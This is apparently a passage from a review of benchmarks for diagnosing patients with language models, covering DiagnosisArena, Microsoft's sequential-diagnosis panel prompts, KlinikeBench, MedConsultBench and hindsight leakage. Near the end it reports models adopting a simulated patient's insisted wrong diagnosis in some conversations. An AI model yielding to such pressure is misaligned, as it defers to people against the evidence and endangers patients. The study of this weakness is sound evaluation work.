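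Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have used all the information in the case descriptions. That is unlikely for the journal cases, since later models solve far more cases from the same series. They also suggest that GPT-4 might reach its answer in its own way and then write it up in the requested style, which would explain why the style makes so little difference.

The Bayesian prompt may have done poorly simply because one of its two examples is faulty. The reasoning in that example gives a 55% probability of a heart attack but concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack. The prompts also came from trial and error with GPT-3.5, so they may not be the best ones for GPT-4.

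### DiagnosisArena

The case conferences come from a single hospital. For a broader test, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiagnosisArena*, collected 4,175 case reports from ten leading journals and kept 1,113, in 28 specialties. They wanted difficult cases because models already do well on "trivial diagnostic tasks", a claim they support by citing Microsoft's study of o1-preview on exam questions. They removed treatment and outcome, which could reveal the diagnosis. They then ran three models twice on each case and discarded any case that a model got right even once.

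On DiagnosisArena, GPT-4o graded each diagnosis as identical to the published one, relevant, or irrelevant, and only identical diagnoses counted as correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.1%, o1 31.1% and DeepSeek-R1 17.8%. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) compares o3's result with its 93.3% on MedQA. The 42-point gap has several causes. DiagnosisArena offers no answer choices, its cases are longer and rarer, and its filter kept only cases that three other models had failed.

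That filter also distorts one of the paper's main conclusions. Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's 13.7-point lead over DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, to R1's training in reasoning. But V3 was one of the three filter models, so the test contains no case that V3 solved in its two tries, and its score of about 4% was bound to be low.

In a multiple-choice version of the same cases, o1 scored 61.9%. It would have scored only about 48% by guessing at random whenever it did not know the diagnosis, so seeing the choices helped it recognise some answers. Baichuan-M1, a medical model with 14 billion parameters, rose from less than 10% to 58.3%. It may have come so close to o1 because most of the wrong choices were mistakes o1 and R1 had made, which those two models were especially likely to choose again.

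### How the sequential diagnosis benchmark works

In all these tests, the model reads the whole case before it answers. Buckley and colleagues instead revealed 377 journal cases to o3 and GPT-4o one event at a time. After the first event, o3 had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth event, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 points and GPT-4o's by 15, so o3's lead came mainly from making better use of the evidence as it came in.

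The models in that experiment could not choose what to find out next, but those in a Microsoft group's study could. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases, from 2017 to 2025, into exchanges between a diagnostician, which can be a model or a doctor, and a "gatekeeper". The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. At each turn, the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

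The gatekeeper is another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, that has the complete case file, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only in response to a question or test that would reveal it in a clinic, and refuses requests that are vague or ask for interpretation. At first, it returned "not available" when the published case did not include a result, which hinted to the diagnostician that the real doctors had not followed that line of enquiry. The final version generates a made-up result that fits the case and does not mark it as made up. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

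A third model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same even if the diagnosis lacks a detail. Doctors also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five, four of which o3 had graded too strictly.

The benchmark also estimates what the diagnosis cost. A visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and ends when the diagnostician orders a test. A program matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up its price in the 2023 list of a large American health system. With *V* visits and test prices *c<sub>j</sub>*, the total is

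$$\text{cost} = 300\,V + \sum_j c_j$$

A diagnostician who asks five questions, orders a $100 blood test and then asks two more questions has spent $700, because the two rounds of questions cost $600 in total. If tests had no price, the best strategy would be to order every test.

### One model in five roles

Nori and colleagues wrote a set of prompts, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, that make one model play a panel of five doctors:

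- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
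- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one version, it sees a running total of its spending and can cancel tests. In another, several panels work on the case independently, and a separate panel chooses the best of their diagnoses.

The plain prompt, by comparison, tells the model to ask questions and order tests until it can make a diagnosis, and explains the format.

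| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases only) | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3, panel with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3, panel without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3, several panels | 85.5 | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered toxic substances within the hospital in its first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this. The total cost was $795.

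### What the panel adds to a plain prompt

The panel prompts raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, more than the 6.3 points Medprompt added to GPT-4's MedQA score over a simple few-shot prompt. Weaker models gained the most. A single panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, or about ten of the 304 cases, which was not statistically significant. Several panels together raised it by a statistically significant 6.9 points, or 21 cases.

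These results are good evidence that prompting can still add a lot when a task leaves room for improvement. A prompt can also influence more here than on an exam question, where the text is fixed, because it changes which questions the model asks and so what evidence it has when it decides. The four clinical-reasoning prompts could not change the evidence in this way.

The cost saving is harder to interpret. At nearly the same accuracy, the panel with a budget spent 69% less than plain o3. But the plain prompt has an instruction to make sure to ask for enough tests and nothing about money, so part of the saving might come from simply telling o3 that tests cost money. The study does not include a plain prompt with one added sentence about cost, which would have separated this effect from the panel's.

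Using several panels resembles Medprompt's vote, except that a final panel, rather than a count, selects the answer. The several panels removed 20% of the single panel's errors, similar to the 16% that Medprompt's vote removed on MedQA.

Repeating a fixed question can improve accuracy much less. In *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, Litwin and Parente (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times on each of 20 multiple-choice case challenges from the journal. It was always right on nine, always wrong on ten and right 90% of the time on the other. A majority vote would have raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 50%. Microsoft's panels probably differ more from run to run, because each collects its own evidence.

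Buckley and colleagues' system, Dr. CaBot, adds tools rather than roles to a reasoning model. It retrieves two similar cases as examples of expert reasoning, much as Medprompt retrieved similar exam questions, and searches 1.6 million article abstracts. On the text tasks of their benchmark, it answered 81% correctly, while o3 alone answered 76%. Part of this gain comes from a task that involves finding the source of a medical claim, where the search tool raised o3's score from 27% to 54%. The overall comparison does not show whether the retrieved cases helped with diagnosis.

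### The comparison with physicians

The physicians' score of 19.9% comes from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had set aside until they finished the system. The best physician got 41% right. On the same cases, o3 with the panel prompts scored 83.9%.

All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist. They were told not to use search engines, other online sources or language models, since they could have found the published cases that way. They were also told to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each. The experiment therefore shows that the system beats generalists working alone and from memory on cases that the journal chose for their difficulty. It does not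 compare the system with a hospital team, and Nori and colleagues ask whether that would be a fairer comparison.

By October 2026, the study had passed peer review, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts the system's accuracy at 83%, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. If both refer to the same comparison, the physicians may have scored as much as 41%, and the fourfold lead from 2025 is out of date.

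### Hindsight in the cases

A gatekeeper that has been given the diagnosis could make it too easy to find, even without naming it. In Microsoft's printed example, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling. The panel first proposed IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, but the blood test for it was normal. It then proposed Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and named the biopsy and X-ray findings that would support it. Both came back as predicted. According to the transcript, the gatekeeper had invented all three results. The panel still had to propose the disease before the gatekeeper supplied the evidence that confirmed it.

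Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured such effects with records of 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital. They gave several simulators the final diagnosis or withheld it, then used a statistical model trained on real patients to predict the diagnosis from the simulated laboratory results. Giving the simulators the diagnosis improved these predictions by at most 1.4 points. Results from prompted gatekeepers carried only 16% to 62% of the information in real results, depending on the gatekeeper and the method.

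The description of the patient mattered far more. Four open models had to choose the correct diagnosis group from 50. They were right in 25.4% of cases when they read the patient's earlier history and what staff had recorded on arrival, and in 39.7% when they read a summary like those used in benchmarks, written by a model from notes made after the diagnosis. Deleting disease names from both texts did not narrow the gap.

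The 14 points are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight because the hospital's data lack the notes that doctors made at the bedside, so the summaries also contain facts that a doctor could have learned by asking. Six models that could order tests gained an average of only 7.2 points from the summaries, and their ranking barely changed.

Microsoft's benchmark has a similar weakness. The opening lines about the 63-year-old woman mention thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels, which the doctors can only have known from a scan. Zhu, Li and Mao's audit does not establish how much Microsoft's gatekeeper gives away, because they tested only laboratory results, with open models. Biopsy and scan reports are free text, which leaves more room for hints.

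### Whole consultations in late 2026

A model can reach the correct diagnosis after a careless consultation. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 35 clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 tasks, each with a simulated patient, a set of clinical tools and a hidden list of requirements. The model has 32 turns to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must make the right diagnosis, use every required tool correctly and ask about every essential topic. Even if the patient volunteers a fact, the model must still ask about that topic to get credit for it.

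| Model | Correct diagnosis (%) | All required tools used (%) | Essential topics covered (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 49.8 | 84.4 | 28.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 39.3 | 88.0 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2 | 35.1 | 87.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8 | 53.8 | 76.5 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4 | 13.8 | 87.8 | 8.1 |

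The best of 31 models diagnosed nine in ten patients correctly but passed fewer than a third of the tasks. Some of this gap arises because a model must use every required tool to pass. A typical task requires five tools, and a model that uses each one 85% of the time will use all five in only 44% of tasks. Fang and colleagues report no scores for clinicians under the same rule, so it is unclear how often a competent doctor would also omit these tools.

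The high diagnostic scores may be partly due to how the clinicians wrote the tasks. They started with a disease and its known symptoms, then described a patient who fit, which tends to produce clearer cases than the ones journals select.

Some models diagnose less accurately in conversation than from a complete record. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received the patient's complete intake record, it diagnosed 63.9% of the cases correctly, more than twice its score in conversation. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 12.9 points higher in conversation. Two models with similar scores on written cases can therefore differ greatly in conversation with a patient.

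*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also scores what happens after the diagnosis. Its cases and rules come from 35,792 real online consultations in China. The model takes a history, makes a diagnosis, proposes treatment and then revises it when the patient raises a new constraint, such as cost. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score for diagnosis alone, 0.76 out of 1. Its score fell to 0.64 when the assessment included the quality of its questions, and to 0.52 for the whole consultation. Revising the treatment was hardest. Gemini succeeded in 49% of cases, compared with 81% in a reference set of real consultations.

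Part of the real doctors' lead comes from the scoring, because Qiao and colleagues based their standard for a good next question on what doctors asked in such consultations. A model therefore loses points for asking sensible questions in a different order.

Built-in reasoning still makes a large difference on this test. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 0.57 to 0.68 on the main diagnoses and from 27% to 40% on revising the treatment. However, neither benchmark compares prompts. Prompting the model to complete the history and the usual examinations before recording a diagnosis might raise the KlinikeBench scores considerably, and would be easy to try.

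### Simulated patients and ordinary ones

Simulated patients are easier to deal with than many real ones. In MedConsultBench, a program matches each question to one of 100 types and returns the corresponding facts. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that real patients may be distressed, misremember or misunderstand. In KlinikeBench, 30 clinicians rated the simulated conversations as slightly more human-like than reference conversations adapted from real ones (3.76 against 3.45 out of 5). The higher rating may reflect conversations that run more smoothly than real ones rather than greater realism.

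Manoranjan and colleagues adapted 1,391 cases from MedQA and DiagnosisArena so that a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When that diagnosis was close to the correct one, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis, either to the patient's or to another, in 41.5%. Microsoft's benchmark cannot detect this weakness because its gatekeeper never argues.

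Published cases may also be in the training data. Microsoft's system did at least as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training ended. Buckley and colleagues and the DiagnosisArena team also found no clear drop on newer cases. These results are reassuring for the models tested, but a model trained in 2026 could have been trained on every case from 2025.

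Buckley and colleagues therefore also used private referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had failed to find a diagnosis. Dr. CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35 cases (49%). For 46 of the patients, however, "correct" meant agreement with the specialists' leading hypothesis, not an established diagnosis. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, Dr. CaBot ranked it first in only six (23%). Solving six such cases would still be useful, but that rate is far below the scores on journal cases.

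Most patients do not have a rare disease. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday practice, with 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Eight physicians questioned the same simulated patients as the AI systems. The general-purpose models received only the instruction "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient", so the test measures them with about as plain a prompt as possible.

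None of Microsoft's 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and that a system detects it in 85% of those who have it but also suspects it in 5% of those who do not. The chance that a patient it flags really has the disease is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.001}{0.85 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.017$$

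About 59 of every 60 warnings would be false, and each could lead to further tests. On a benchmark where every patient has the disease, the same system would score 85%.
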